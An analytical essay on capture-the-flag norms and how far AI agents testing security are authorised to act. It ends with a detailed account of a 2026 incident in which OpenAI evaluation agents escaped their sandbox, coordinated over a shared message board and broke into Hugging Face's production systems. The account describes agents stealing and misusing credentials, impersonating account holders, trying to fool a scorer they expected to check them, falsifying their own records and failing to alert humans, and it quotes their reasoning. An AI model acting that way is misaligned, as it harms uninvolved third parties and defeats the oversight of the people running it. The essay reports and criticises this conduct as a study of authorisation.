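# Capture-the-flag norms and authorisation: when may an AI agent probe someone else's systems?

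## What capture-the-flag exercises are and why AI agents take part in them

A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, is a computer security contest in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. DEF CON, a hacker conference, has hosted a well-known CTF since 1996, and universities, companies and military academies use the format to teach, recruit and train. AI developers also give CTF tasks to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line or a browser to pursue a task over many steps. The developers treat the results as a measure of how well a model can attack a computer.

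CTF players do things that could get them taken to court elsewhere, but they have permission because the organisers control the systems and have invited the attack. The limits of that permission are less clear when the player is software that runs unattended for hours and may find a way onto the open internet. The question became practical in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test.

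### The two main formats

A flag is usually the contest's name followed by a phrase or random characters in curly brackets. Janse van Rensburg and Baker explain in *CTF Events* (2021), a survey of competitions for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that this fixed format lets players recognise a flag at once and lets a scoring system award points without a judge.

Most contests follow the jeopardy format, a set of separate puzzles that teams can solve in almost any order. A puzzle comes as a file to download, a remote server to attack, or both. In a simple case, the server runs a program that mishandles over-long input. The player sends it too much text, which makes it crash and print the flag. The organisers set up the servers so that one team cannot disturb another's attempt.

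In the attack-defence format, teams attack one another. For example, every team might receive a server with the same faulty message board on it. One team finds the fault, repairs its own copy, and then exploits the fault on the servers of slower rivals. Teams typically earn points at regular intervals, perhaps every minute, for each machine they hold. They also have to keep their services running, so no team can win by just shutting its servers down. *CTF WTF*, an introduction on the competition-listing site CTFtime, also describes a mixed type that combines the two formats.

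Some related events ask players to look for unknown flaws in real, widely used software instead of solving artificial puzzles. Players can still work on a copy that the organisers supply, so they can find a flaw in a browser, for example, without using it on a stranger's computer.

### How a test of an agent works

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how much damage it could do in the wrong hands, and a CTF is a cheap way to get a fairly clear answer. The environment is controlled, and success is unambiguous because the agent has to submit the right flag. Anthropic enters its Claude models in public contests partly because the human entrants provide a baseline that no private test has. Researchers have also built platforms that use old CTF challenges to train agents.

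In the usual set-up, the agent receives a task text with the puzzle's name, a description and any files. It has at least a command line, on which it can write and run programs. It works inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems. If the puzzle needs a server to attack, the testers run that server separately and let the agent connect to it. The agent reasons about the next step, runs a command, reads the output and repeats the process until it submits a valid flag or uses up its allowance of time or money. A scorer compares the submitted string with the correct one, which doesn't show how the agent obtained the flag.

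Commercial models run behind cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking-related requests or outputs. Developers often loosen these filters or switch them off when testing what the model itself can do, because the results would otherwise partly measure the filters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* notes that its cyber results for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, reflect a special form of access called Daybreak Blue and not the configuration that ordinary customers get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the reason when it describes an outside group's biology tests, for which the testers turned off the production filters to draw out as much of the model's capability as possible. An agent in a capability test may therefore lack a safeguard that the public version has, so the test relies more on the sandbox to prevent harm.

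### Agents against human teams

The most detailed comparison between agents and people comes from Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. They ran a 24-hour contest on a university campus with 95 players, 41 of whom joined the study. The 17 puzzles, worth 7,700 points in total, were previously unpublished, so no model could have memorised the answers.

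Alongside the human contest, the researchers tested four autonomous agents on the same puzzles: Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding assistant), two agents that academic groups had designed for CTFs, and a private company's security agent. Each ran on three Claude models of different strength, making twelve combinations. An agent had up to three attempts at a puzzle, with a spending limit of $1 to $20 per attempt depending on the model. The private company's agent did best, solving 12 of the 17 puzzles in about four hours of running time for less than $100. Its 4,900 points were enough for second place among the human teams. Claude Code came next with 4,600 points, and the weakest combination solved one puzzle.

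Most of the human participants in the study were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never played a CTF, so the agents did not beat a professional field. The private agent's own developers ran it, at the researchers' request, and the Claude Code score is the best of six versions of the prompt. Still, agents also beat most of their human competitors in two much larger tournaments by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*.

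Two details of the campus study bear on authorisation. When the private agent ran alone, it failed one puzzle because it spent its whole budget trying to start a program that needed a screen, on a machine that had none. When its developers later went back to the puzzle with a person helping, that person also had to supply a list of common passwords by hand because a firewall had blocked the download. The missing screen and the firewall were features of the agent's working environment, not parts of the puzzle. An agent that treats every obstacle as something to get past has no obvious reason to handle them differently from the defences it is supposed to break.

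Most human players who used an AI assistant had said beforehand that they wanted to understand its commands before running them. But they sent back the output a median of 23 seconds after the assistant suggested a command, and they looked at a command and rejected it in fewer than 1% of cases. At least under time pressure, a person at the keyboard is a weaker check on what gets attacked than one might hope.

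The newest model in that study came out in September 2025, and agents have improved considerably since. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) returned to a set of CTF challenges from an earlier experiment at RAND, a research institute, in which people with AI help had almost never solved the harder ones. Claude Code, now running on two newer models, solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its internal CTF test because it was saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish between them. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside security firm Irregular reports that the model scored 100% on Irregular's individual challenges in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% in evasion. Irregular saw no successful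 attack on a fully hardened target.

As CTFs become saturated, testers are moving to more realistic exercises. The tests that OpenAI now uses in place of its CTF include real browser engines with real flaws. In one of these tests, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI is now reporting to the software's maintainers. That test stayed within its bounds, but the more realistic an exercise is, the harder it is for an agent to tell from a system's appearance whether that system is part of the exercise.

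### Four layers of systems

An agent working on a CTF task may encounter four kinds of system, and the case for letting it attack them is different for each.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Example from the campus contest |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The systems that the players or the agent may attack | The puzzle files and the vulnerable servers |
| Contest infrastructure | The scoreboard, scorer, network and host machines that run the exercise | The platform that recorded each flag |
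| Operator's own systems | The machines and accounts of the person or organisation that runs the agent | The computer on which an agent ran |
| Third-party systems | Anything owned by someone who neither runs the exercise nor takes part in it | An outside website from which an agent might download a tool |

In a developer's laboratory, the same company often runs both the exercise and the agent, so it owns both the contest infrastructure and the operator's systems. The distinction still matters because a break-in does different harm in each. An agent that tampers with the scorer spoils a measurement, while one that escapes its sandbox removes the barrier that protects everyone else.

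An agent can use a layer without attacking it. The better agents in the campus study could install tools as they needed them, which ordinarily means downloading them from someone else's server, as any visitor might. An agent can also learn things from the infrastructure without breaking in. In one of its biology tests, OpenAI found that some interim versions of Astra had worked out the number of correct answers, which the task did not disclose, from the name of a setting in the test environment. Problems start when an agent probes a system, by testing it for weaknesses or using one to get in.

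An agent needs authorisation to probe someone else's system. Authorisation is permission to access a system for stated acts, given by someone entitled to give it. Its scope is the systems, methods and times that the permission covers. A contest's organisers can authorise attacks on their puzzles and, if they choose, on their scoreboard. An operator can authorise an agent to probe the operator's own network. Neither can authorise access to a system that belongs to someone else.

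### The claim in its strongest form

One could make a serious case for defending an agent that strayed beyond its target. Players in a CTF score only by finding the flag. Janse van Rensburg and Baker write that players given a file may use "any means to find the flag within the files". Players also admire unintended solutions, which reach the flag in a way the puzzle's author did not foresee, because much of an attacker's work is spotting what a designer has overlooked.

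Evaluators can also accept a route to the goal that they did not intend. In ExploitBench, a test on known flaws in a browser engine, Astra received the description of one flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw in the same engine and used it to reach the goal. OpenAI reports a perfect score on the test. It does not treat the switch as a breach, and mentions it only as a sign that the model's memory of old flaws may have inflated the result.

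The operator's instructions can also be read as permission. The operator has told the agent to think like an attacker, has perhaps trained it on many similar tasks, and has turned off its usual filters. The developers of the winning agent in the campus study say they simply told it to "solve the challenge". On this view, an agent that finds a way into the machine next door, or into a server across the internet that seems to hold the answer, is doing what its operator asked, and an operator who wanted less should have written a narrower task.

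The examples support this well while the agent stays on the target, but rather poorly once it leaves. "Any means" applies to files that the organisers have handed over. Astra's substitute flaw was in the engine the testers had given it. Where a contest involves live attacks across a network, organisers usually route players through a private network, partly to prevent accidental attacks on bystanders. Janse van Rensburg and Baker add that players must still aim only at "strictly in-scope targets". The defender needs either a custom that covers a third party's server or an argument for extending the existing custom that far.

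The defence also treats fair play, lawfulness and moral permissibility as the same thing, but an act can meet one of these standards and fail another. Two teams that secretly swap flags are cheating, even though they have not broken into any system. Fair play depends on each contest's rules, since one contest may forbid attacks on its scoreboard while another invites them. If an organiser mistypes an address and lists a stranger's server as a target, a team that attacks it has played fairly. But the stranger never agreed to the attack, and the organiser had no power to agree on the stranger's behalf. Whether the team has broken the law is a matter for local statutes and courts, and whether it has acted wrongly depends on things like the harm done and what the team had reason to believe.

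CTF norms bear directly only on whether a player competed fairly. They can also be evidence about whether an action was legal or moral, for instance by showing what a system's owner consented to or what a player could reasonably have assumed. But the owner of a third-party system has usually never heard of the contest, so its norms are weak evidence of that owner's consent.

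## What the written rules of competitions and security testing permit

All well-known security competitions, from those for schoolchildren to those for the world's best teams, let players attack only systems that the organisers control or that competitors have brought into the game, not those of bystanders. Their published rules differ on almost everything else, including how far a player may stray from the puzzle author's intended solution.

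### Four rulebooks

Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF for middle and high school students. Under picoCTF's 2025 *Competition Rules*, it is cheating to attack the scoring server, another team or machines "not explicitly designated as targets", or to block other people's access to a machine. Players may attack only what the university has marked as a target, so it doesn't have to list every outside system that is off limits. Within those limits, the university encourages "novel and creative" solutions. Players may use any tool they find online, but they may not ask people online for help.

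The DEF CON capture-the-flag contest gets new organisers every few years, so it has no permanent rulebook. DEF CON chose the Benevolent Bureau of Birds to run it in 2026. LegitBS's *Finals 2013 Rules* barred teams from making physical attacks, attacking the game infrastructure or "rooting" their jail (taking full control of the closed environment the organisers had put them in). The organisers added that "The rules are not to be gamed" and invited anyone in doubt to ask.

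Five years later, the Order of the Overflow ran the contest. In its *A New Order for a New Era*, the group gave teams the network addresses of their opponents' services and told them to break in. It said it would thank any team that reported a flaw in the contest's infrastructure and expel, without appeal, any team that exploited one. Overloading a service would also get a team expelled, as would unplugging a rival's power or network cable, even by accident.

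CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, runs the President's Cup, a contest for federal employees and military personnel. Players in 2026 worked on virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one. CISA barred them from escaping these machines, tampering with the system that hosted them, getting into another player's machine or trying to reach networks outside the competition. It also cut the virtual machines off from the internet, except for two software package repositories, and prohibited any attempt to get around the block. A player who ran into a firewall, as one agent did in the campus contest, would have known from these rules that it was a boundary rather than part of the challenge.

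Hack The Box, a training platform, is more relaxed. It tells members to keep to the address they have been given, but adds that it is "not the end of the world" if they try to hack gateways and other machines on its private network. If they succeed, they must do no damage and tell the company at once. The company can be lenient because it owns the gateways. Members may not attack one another, or even connect to one another's computers. Hack The Box has a separate disclosure programme for flaws in its wider infrastructure.

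| Layer or conduct | picoCTF, 2025 | Order of the Overflow, DEF CON 2018 | CISA, President's Cup 2026 | Hack The Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Designated machines and problems | Rival teams' services | Machines in the challenge network | The address supplied |
| Contest infrastructure | Off limits | Report flaws, never attack | Off limits, including the internet block | Attempts on gateways tolerated, successes reported |
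| Other players | Off limits | Attack their game services; leave their power and network lines alone | Off limits | Off limits |
| Denial of service | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Third-party systems | Off limits, because not designated | Not mentioned | Off limits | Off limits, because not an intended machine |

Of the four sets of rules, only the 2018 DEF CON rules do not cover outside systems. That omission is a weak basis for claiming permission, because the organisers had given every team the private network addresses of its targets, so no team needed to look for more.

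### Systems outside the game

Other organisers explicitly address attacks on outsiders. TryHackMe (2026), another training platform, has the fullest such policy, which took effect on 28 August. Users may not attack or scan anything outside their assigned lab from the platform's machines, or send traffic out of the lab to a third party's network or their own. Under Czech Technical University's *Rules*, each student receives a container, an isolated environment for running programs. Students may attack one another's containers but may not use their own to attack anyone on the internet.

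Some rules also protect bystanders in the same building. EverSec's *Competition Rules* for a contest at a 2026 hacker conference told players to leave alone the conference network, attendees' devices and any external service. CEROC's *CPTC Rules*, for a student security-testing competition, forbid players even to run a port scan on the institutions hosting the event, although a port scan only checks which services a machine offers and does not break into it.

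Players can use outside systems as tools as well as attack them. KoreLogic, which ran a password-cracking contest at DEF CON in 2026, let teams use any number of computers, anywhere in the world, provided they were authorised to use them. Using a stolen computer account would presumably have made a team faster, but it would have broken the rules even if the team attacked only the passwords supplied.

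Tasks that sent players onto the open internet come closest to an exception. In a 2022 history of CTF abuses, the veteran player Coldwind recalls a once-popular type of task in which a team had to visit a web page from as many countries as possible. Most teams used proxy services or asked friends to click on a link. Coldwind has also heard of teams that hacked strangers' home routers, which he calls "trading in ethics and legality for CTF points". In another kind of task, organisers hid a flag on the social media profile of an invented person, and a few players demanded the flag from real people with the same name. He advises organisers not to build tasks on services they can't reasonably control.

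Coldwind warns that some of his material is hearsay, and the router story is an example. Still, it is probably the closest human precedent for an agent that uses a stranger's server to get the flag. The design of the task almost encouraged players to use other people's connections, yet Coldwind, who clearly enjoys clever tricks, still thought hacking the routers was wrong.

### Unintended solutions and hacked scoreboards

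A player who reaches the flag through a flaw that the challenge's author missed has still broken what the organisers asked them to break, and may have shown more skill than the author meant to test. But editing the scoreboard earns points without solving the puzzle and ruins the ranking for everyone else. Organisers can also restart one broken puzzle, while a broken scoring system may end the contest. Fluid Attacks, a security company, therefore lets players attack their own instance of a challenge but not the platform that serves it.

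Some organisers have stricter rules on unintended solutions. Under GCU's *Competition Rules*, players face disqualification for "exploiting unintended solutions or vulnerabilities in the infrastructure". The words "in the infrastructure" may limit both halves of the phrase or only the second, but a careful player would have to assume that both are banned. USI's *Welcome to Computer Networking CTF (Capture The Flag) Assignment* requires students to report any unintended solution they find immediately. US Cyber Games' *Season VI, US Cyber Open CTFs* limits players to interacting with challenge services "as intended". Competitions therefore don't always let players use any means even on the target, although the defence of an agent that strays beyond it relies on that freedom.

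It can also be hard to tell which systems are part of the puzzle and which are part of the platform running it. One reader of Coldwind's history describes an attack-defence contest in which each team ran all its services on one machine. A team broke into a single service, used a previously unknown flaw to take over the whole machine, and collected the flags for all the other services. LegitBS had banned what looks like the same move at DEF CON in 2013. In RabaCTF, another attack-defence contest, escaping a container does not by itself end a team's game, but the team must avoid locking out other teams or disrupting essential services.

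Players disagree about borderline cases. Coldwind considers it abuse to open unreleased puzzles by guessing their web addresses, but he thinks it is proper preparation to study what the organisers have recently worked on. He isn't sure about reusing an attack that another team carelessly left on a shared machine.

Asking the organisers can settle such a case. Coldwind once saw a player try to take a sheet of paper with another team's password on it, and the player's team received a penalty. A commenter replied that their own team had done the same at the 2014 Nuit du Hack finals, after first asking the organisers, who said it was fine.

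Coldwind writes that years ago, people often saw even attacks on the scoreboard as within the spirit of the competition. Organisers would take away the points a team had awarded itself, then give it bonus points for finding the flaw.

Google has turned that custom into a formal programme. It developed kCTF, free software for hosting CTF puzzles, and its *kCTF VRP Setup* invites researchers to attack the software by breaking out of the sandbox around a puzzle or by reaching the flags of other puzzles. Google wants to know about breakouts because they would let players solve puzzles in unintended ways. In *Roses are red, Violets are blue* (Vela, 2022), Google offered between $20,000 and $91,337 for attacks that worked in its test lab. The eligible flaws included ones in Linux, which runs on a large share of the world's servers, until Google moved those to a separate programme in 2023. A researcher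 could thus demonstrate a flaw that affected millions of machines by breaking into one that Google had set aside for the purpose.

### Accidents, automation and asking first

All four organisers in the table ban denial of service (making a system unavailable by flooding or crashing it). Coldwind says players usually cause it unwittingly, often because newcomers try to guess an answer by sending thousands of attempts. RabaCTF prohibits attacks that put excessive load on a team's server "even if done unintentionally". The National Cyber League, a US student contest, allows players to run automated tools only on specified targets. An AI agent can send requests much faster than a person typing, so these rules matter more for it than for most human players.

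The organisers who welcome AI have not widened the scope of authorised testing for it. OWASP's *The Fine Print* set the terms for a 2026 contest at DEF CON in which players found and repaired flaws in six deliberately vulnerable applications. OWASP encouraged players to use AI tools and called this "part of the intended workflow", but authorised testing only on each player's own copy of those applications. An agent therefore had no permission to test any other application, or the same applications on a stranger's server.

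Scope can also depend on the date. In a contest run by MITRE, an American research organisation, student teams design secure devices and then attack one another's designs. They may attack only the designs marked as targets, and only after entering the attack phase. A team that is unsure whether a component is in scope must ask the organisers before attacking it. The National Cyber League likewise tells players to ask first if they don't know whether something is allowed.

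Players who have already gone too far are usually required to stop and report it. GovTech's *Rules*, for a Singapore government contest in 2022, required a team that broke something by mistake to tell the organisers immediately so that they could restore the service. An organiser can forgive such a mistake on its own systems, but if the system belongs to a third party, its owner also needs to be told and may be much less forgiving.

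### Rules of engagement in professional testing

A penetration test is an attack that an organisation commissions on its own systems to check their security. Testers work under rules of engagement, a document that sets out what they may do. The US standards institute NIST gives a widely used model in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008). The client and the testers agree on the rules before the test begins, which then authorise the testers to carry out the listed activities without asking permission each time.

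NIST's template has places for the addresses of the systems to test, any systems that are off limits, the schedule, the permitted techniques and the handling of data. The parties also write down when the testers must stop, and what to do if the testers damage the network or encounter a real attacker. With good rules, the parties settle in advance many of the questions that would otherwise come up when a tester has just found a way into something unexpected.

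A client can permit testers to do things that almost every contest forbids, such as deceive its staff, enter its buildings or use stolen passwords to move from one machine to the next. None of this is improper if the client has agreed to it and has the right to agree. Whether an agent may use a password it has found therefore depends on whether the permission covers the system that the password opens.

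Ownership needs more careful checking in penetration testing than in a contest, where the organisers have built the target. A client's list of addresses may contain a mistake or include machines rented from a hosting company. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, written by a group of practitioners, tells testers to verify that the client owns the targets before they attack. It warns that a careless tester could otherwise break into a machine belonging to a hospital or a government agency. It also advises testers to deal with hosting companies and other third parties during planning, since the client's signature may not be enough.

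By this standard, a CTF prompt specifies very little. "Solve the challenge" contains no list of addresses, no exclusions and no instruction to stop. Professional testers would ask the client about those gaps before starting work, rather than choose the interpretation that gave them the most freedom.

### Scope and safe harbour in bug bounties

A bug bounty programme is a company's standing invitation to the public to look for flaws in its systems, with payment for useful reports. Researchers don't negotiate a contract with the company, so the published scope defines what they may test. The company Honeygain (2024), which asked university students to test its website, listed the site and its dashboard as in scope and excluded any service "not expressly listed", including connected and internal ones. A student who followed a link from the dashboard to an unlisted Honeygain server would have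 left the authorised area.

That clause closely resembles one in the template for vulnerability disclosure policies that the US cybersecurity agency published for federal agencies in 2020. Under the template, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to confirm that it exists. They may not use it to take data, keep lasting access or move on to other systems. If they come across sensitive data, they must stop and notify the agency whose systems they are testing.

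In return, many programmes offer a safe harbour, a promise by the owner to treat research in good faith as authorised and not to take legal action over it. How far this protects the researcher is a question of law. The promise binds only the owner. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for others, says in its standard safe harbour text that its clients cannot authorise research on a third party's infrastructure, and that the third party is not bound by the promise.

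### The dispute over Instagram

In October 2015 Wes Wineberg, a researcher who also worked on contract for the security company Synack, followed a friend's tip to an Instagram server. Facebook owned Instagram and included it in its bug bounty programme. Wineberg found he could run commands on the server and reported the flaw. He then recovered some weak employee passwords from the machine, used them to log in to its control panel, and reported that too.

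The server also held credentials for Instagram's file storage at Amazon. These gave access to only a small part of the storage, but Wineberg found a second set of credentials there that gave access to far more. He downloaded material including source code and secret keys, and reported this last discovery in December. Facebook had already awarded him $2,500 for the original flaw, but it refused to reward his other findings.

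Wineberg gave his side in a blog post, *Instagram's Million Dollar Bug* (2015). Facebook asked researchers to make a good-faith effort to avoid violating privacy or disrupting services, and he believed he had done so because he had avoided the storage that seemed to hold users' data. He argued that Facebook's policy, unlike those of some other companies, did not require researchers to stop once they had found a way in. He also thought Facebook was playing down a disastrous weakness. He was angriest that Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, had phoned the head of Synack and raised the possibility of involving lawyers or the police, although Wineberg had been working independently.

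Stamos answered the same day in a post titled *Bug Bounty Ethics*. He wrote that the original flaw was real, but that other people had also reported it and Facebook had paid Wineberg for his report. He objected to Wineberg using the credentials to take data, which the bounty programme did not authorise and which, he thought, added nothing that Facebook needed to fix the flaw. He argued that if Facebook accepted this behaviour, people with worse motives could download private data and call it research. He denied threatening legal action or asking Synack to dismiss anyone, and said he had called the company because Wineberg had used a Synack email address. He conceded that Facebook should make its policy more explicit.

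The two men agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether permission to find a flaw includes permission to use whatever it reveals. Wineberg's complaint about the wording was fair, and he had some reason to argue that a company can't judge how serious a weakness is until someone has followed it to the end. But he could have reported the first set of credentials without trying them, and Facebook could have checked for itself what they opened. His strongest argument was that the rules had not told him to stop, which explains why he continued but is weaker evidence that Facebook had agreed to it.

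Even when he went furthest, Wineberg was looking at the data of a company that had publicly invited people to test its security. An agent that finds and uses a password for an uninvolved company's server has no such invitation to interpret.

### What developers' rules ask of their models

AI developers have begun to write down how their models should handle such questions. In September 2025, OpenAI added a section on autonomy to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Under this section, a model working on a long task with access to the outside world should act within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects, such as costs or data exposure, are acceptable, and when the model must pause for clarification or approval. OpenAI also asks its models to prefer actions that cause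 little disruption and are easy to reverse, and to check with the user when a side effect might be unwelcome.

This resembles a set of rules of engagement, except that the agreement is only between the model and the people who instruct it, and leaves out any outsider whose server the model might reach.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes the conduct of a conscientious professional as its model. The standards it lists include staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do, and not harming third parties on behalf of a client. The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, one of which covers cyber operations with a clearly harmful offensive purpose and the potential for substantial damage. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server to find a flag might not fall under that prohibition, because its purpose is to finish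 an exercise, but the professional standards would still apply to it.

On a long task, Claude may meet a failed test, a refused permission or a delay while someone confirms a step. Anthropic asks it to watch for reasoning that conveniently allows it to finish, and to be especially careful before concluding that a boundary does not apply or that the situation isn't real. Stopping to ask can take a lot of time, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for useful work in the meantime. But a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

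If Claude has no legitimate way to do a task, Anthropic would rather it say that it can't do the task as specified than get around a safeguard. CTF scoring, however, gives full points to an agent that leaves its scope to get the right flag and none to one that stops at the edge and reports the problem.

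## The Hugging Face intrusion: agents that knew they were out of scope

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents taking an OpenAI security test left their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face. Nothing in their instructions allowed this, and some acknowledged that in writing before going ahead. Their records are unusually direct evidence of how agents reason when they reach the limits of their authorisation.

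OpenAI published a technical account of the intrusion on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside view, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from their report. They say that, apart from cases they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

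### The exercise and its rules

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in the form of a CTF. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks built from real flaws, rather than invented ones, in ordinary programs, the V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), an agent receives the faulty source code, an input that triggers the flaw and a container to work in. It has to turn the crash into a working attack and capture a flag.

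OpenAI's rules were stricter than those of many contests. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This ruled out unintended solutions even against the target. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service.

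Some tasks had no legitimate solution. A flaw that crashes a program does not always let an attacker take control of it, and the benchmark's makers could not easily tell which flaws would. They estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The second figure may be lower partly because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could pass an impossible task by getting the flag some other way.

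### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

There were warnings before the intrusion. In June, agents on the same benchmark took administrator control of the software service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. The agents' heavy use brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw they had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, launching tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days.

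On 8 July, one of these agents decided its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the shared service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Others replied. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them eventually used this message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents got onto the internet through flaws in the software service, then combined exposed user credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to spread through its systems. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the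 rest the next day. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own test on 20 July.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though with its filters on.

Between them, the agents tried to swap their targets for easier versions, looked for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face was one of several outsiders affected. The agents took over an application that someone was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. They also used a leaked credential to store files in a stranger's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

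### What the agents were looking for

The agents did not need Hugging Face to get their flags. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could calculate the right answer to any task, which would have passed if they had submitted it.

They held back because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a second check would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents spent days trying to get around it. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% falsified parts of it in small trials.

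This is a problem for anyone who defends the agents by citing the custom that any route to the flag is allowed. A player who believed in that custom would have submitted the answer. The agents expected the scorer to reject it, and looked for a way to appear to have followed the rules.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

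| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

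The scorer was the main motive for roughly 60% and solutions or earlier transcripts for about 30%, though the investigators did not check these tags in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions and calls the behaviour reward hacking, or earning a task's score in a way that defeats what the task was meant to measure. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because an agent could use another agent's transcript either to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer had judged it. Neither use would have shown that the agent could exploit the flaw it had been given.

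The agents came closest to treating Hugging Face as part of the exercise when some of them thought it might be hosting part of the scorer, or even the targets. One of the leading agents told others to look for a connection, although it wrote that the systems were probably separate. They found none, and the leading agent seems to have lost interest. The investigators could not determine whether the agents had good grounds for the idea. Even if the idea had been right, Hugging Face would have been hosting contest infrastructure, which the instructions did not allow them to attack either.

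### What they wrote about scope

Here, an agent "knew" it was out of scope if its chain of thought stated the limit correctly. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues report that agents often acknowledged that their behaviour was unintended. They found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face, or cheating in any other way, was an intended part of the task.

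However, that finding comes from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts. If one agent in ten had believed the attack was allowed, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about 4% of the time, and a sample of 10 about 35% of the time. The scans therefore make it unlikely that most agents thought they had permission, but a minority may have.

The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). They caught it making mistakes and often adopting the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A reader with that bias would probably accept an agent's excuse too readily. The scans still turned up no such excuse, which is some evidence against a widespread belief in permission. The quotations are firmer evidence than the counts,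 although they show only what particular agents wrote.

A few agents held back. One worked out that another agent was probably behind some malicious datasets on Hugging Face, judged the activity malicious and decided to keep away from it. Another had obtained a key that would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided on ethical grounds not to do either, but kept using stolen credentials to explore the company's systems.

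In the oddest case, an agent found that the application the agents had taken over on Modal gave it access to someone's email credentials. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access, but wondered whether that would be social engineering (getting access by deceiving people), so it asked the message board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea, and the first one obeyed. The agent that objected has the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and first got the company's servers to disclose private data.

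The veto was sound, because the email would have come from a hijacked account. But it was strange for the agents to refuse to send the dataset's owner a dishonest request when they were already taking private data without asking. Of all the plans in the two reports, the email came closest to asking permission from someone entitled to give it.

These scruples rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to report anything, but did not look for one. Contest organisers tell players who are unsure about scope to ask, but this advice is of little use to an agent that has nobody to ask or does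 not think to ask.

### Credentials that were already public

The agents got their first Hugging Face credentials without breaking into anything. OpenAI says that one agent found 14 of them in a public dataset on 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. The credentials belonged to ordinary users, and anyone on the internet could have copied them. One might argue that a person who leaves credentials in public has accepted that others will use them.

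But authorisation has to come from someone entitled to give it. An account holder could perhaps publish a credential to let others use the account, but neither report suggests that these users did. They far more likely exposed the credentials by accident, which made a break-in easier but did not mean they agreed to it.

The agents also used the stolen accounts to impersonate their owners. One agent, choosing between stolen credentials to request access to a restricted dataset, picked an account that looked well established because the request was more likely to succeed. Some of the agents' requests did succeed. OpenAI has seen no sign that the agents opened accounts of their own, so the dataset owners presumably thought they were granting access to the real account holders, who had not asked for it.

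Even if exposure amounted to permission, it would not cover most of what happened. The exposed credentials opened users' accounts, but the agents exploited flaws to take the credentials for Hugging Face's production systems from the company's own servers. Neither report describes an agent relying on a public invitation like the one Wineberg had at Instagram.

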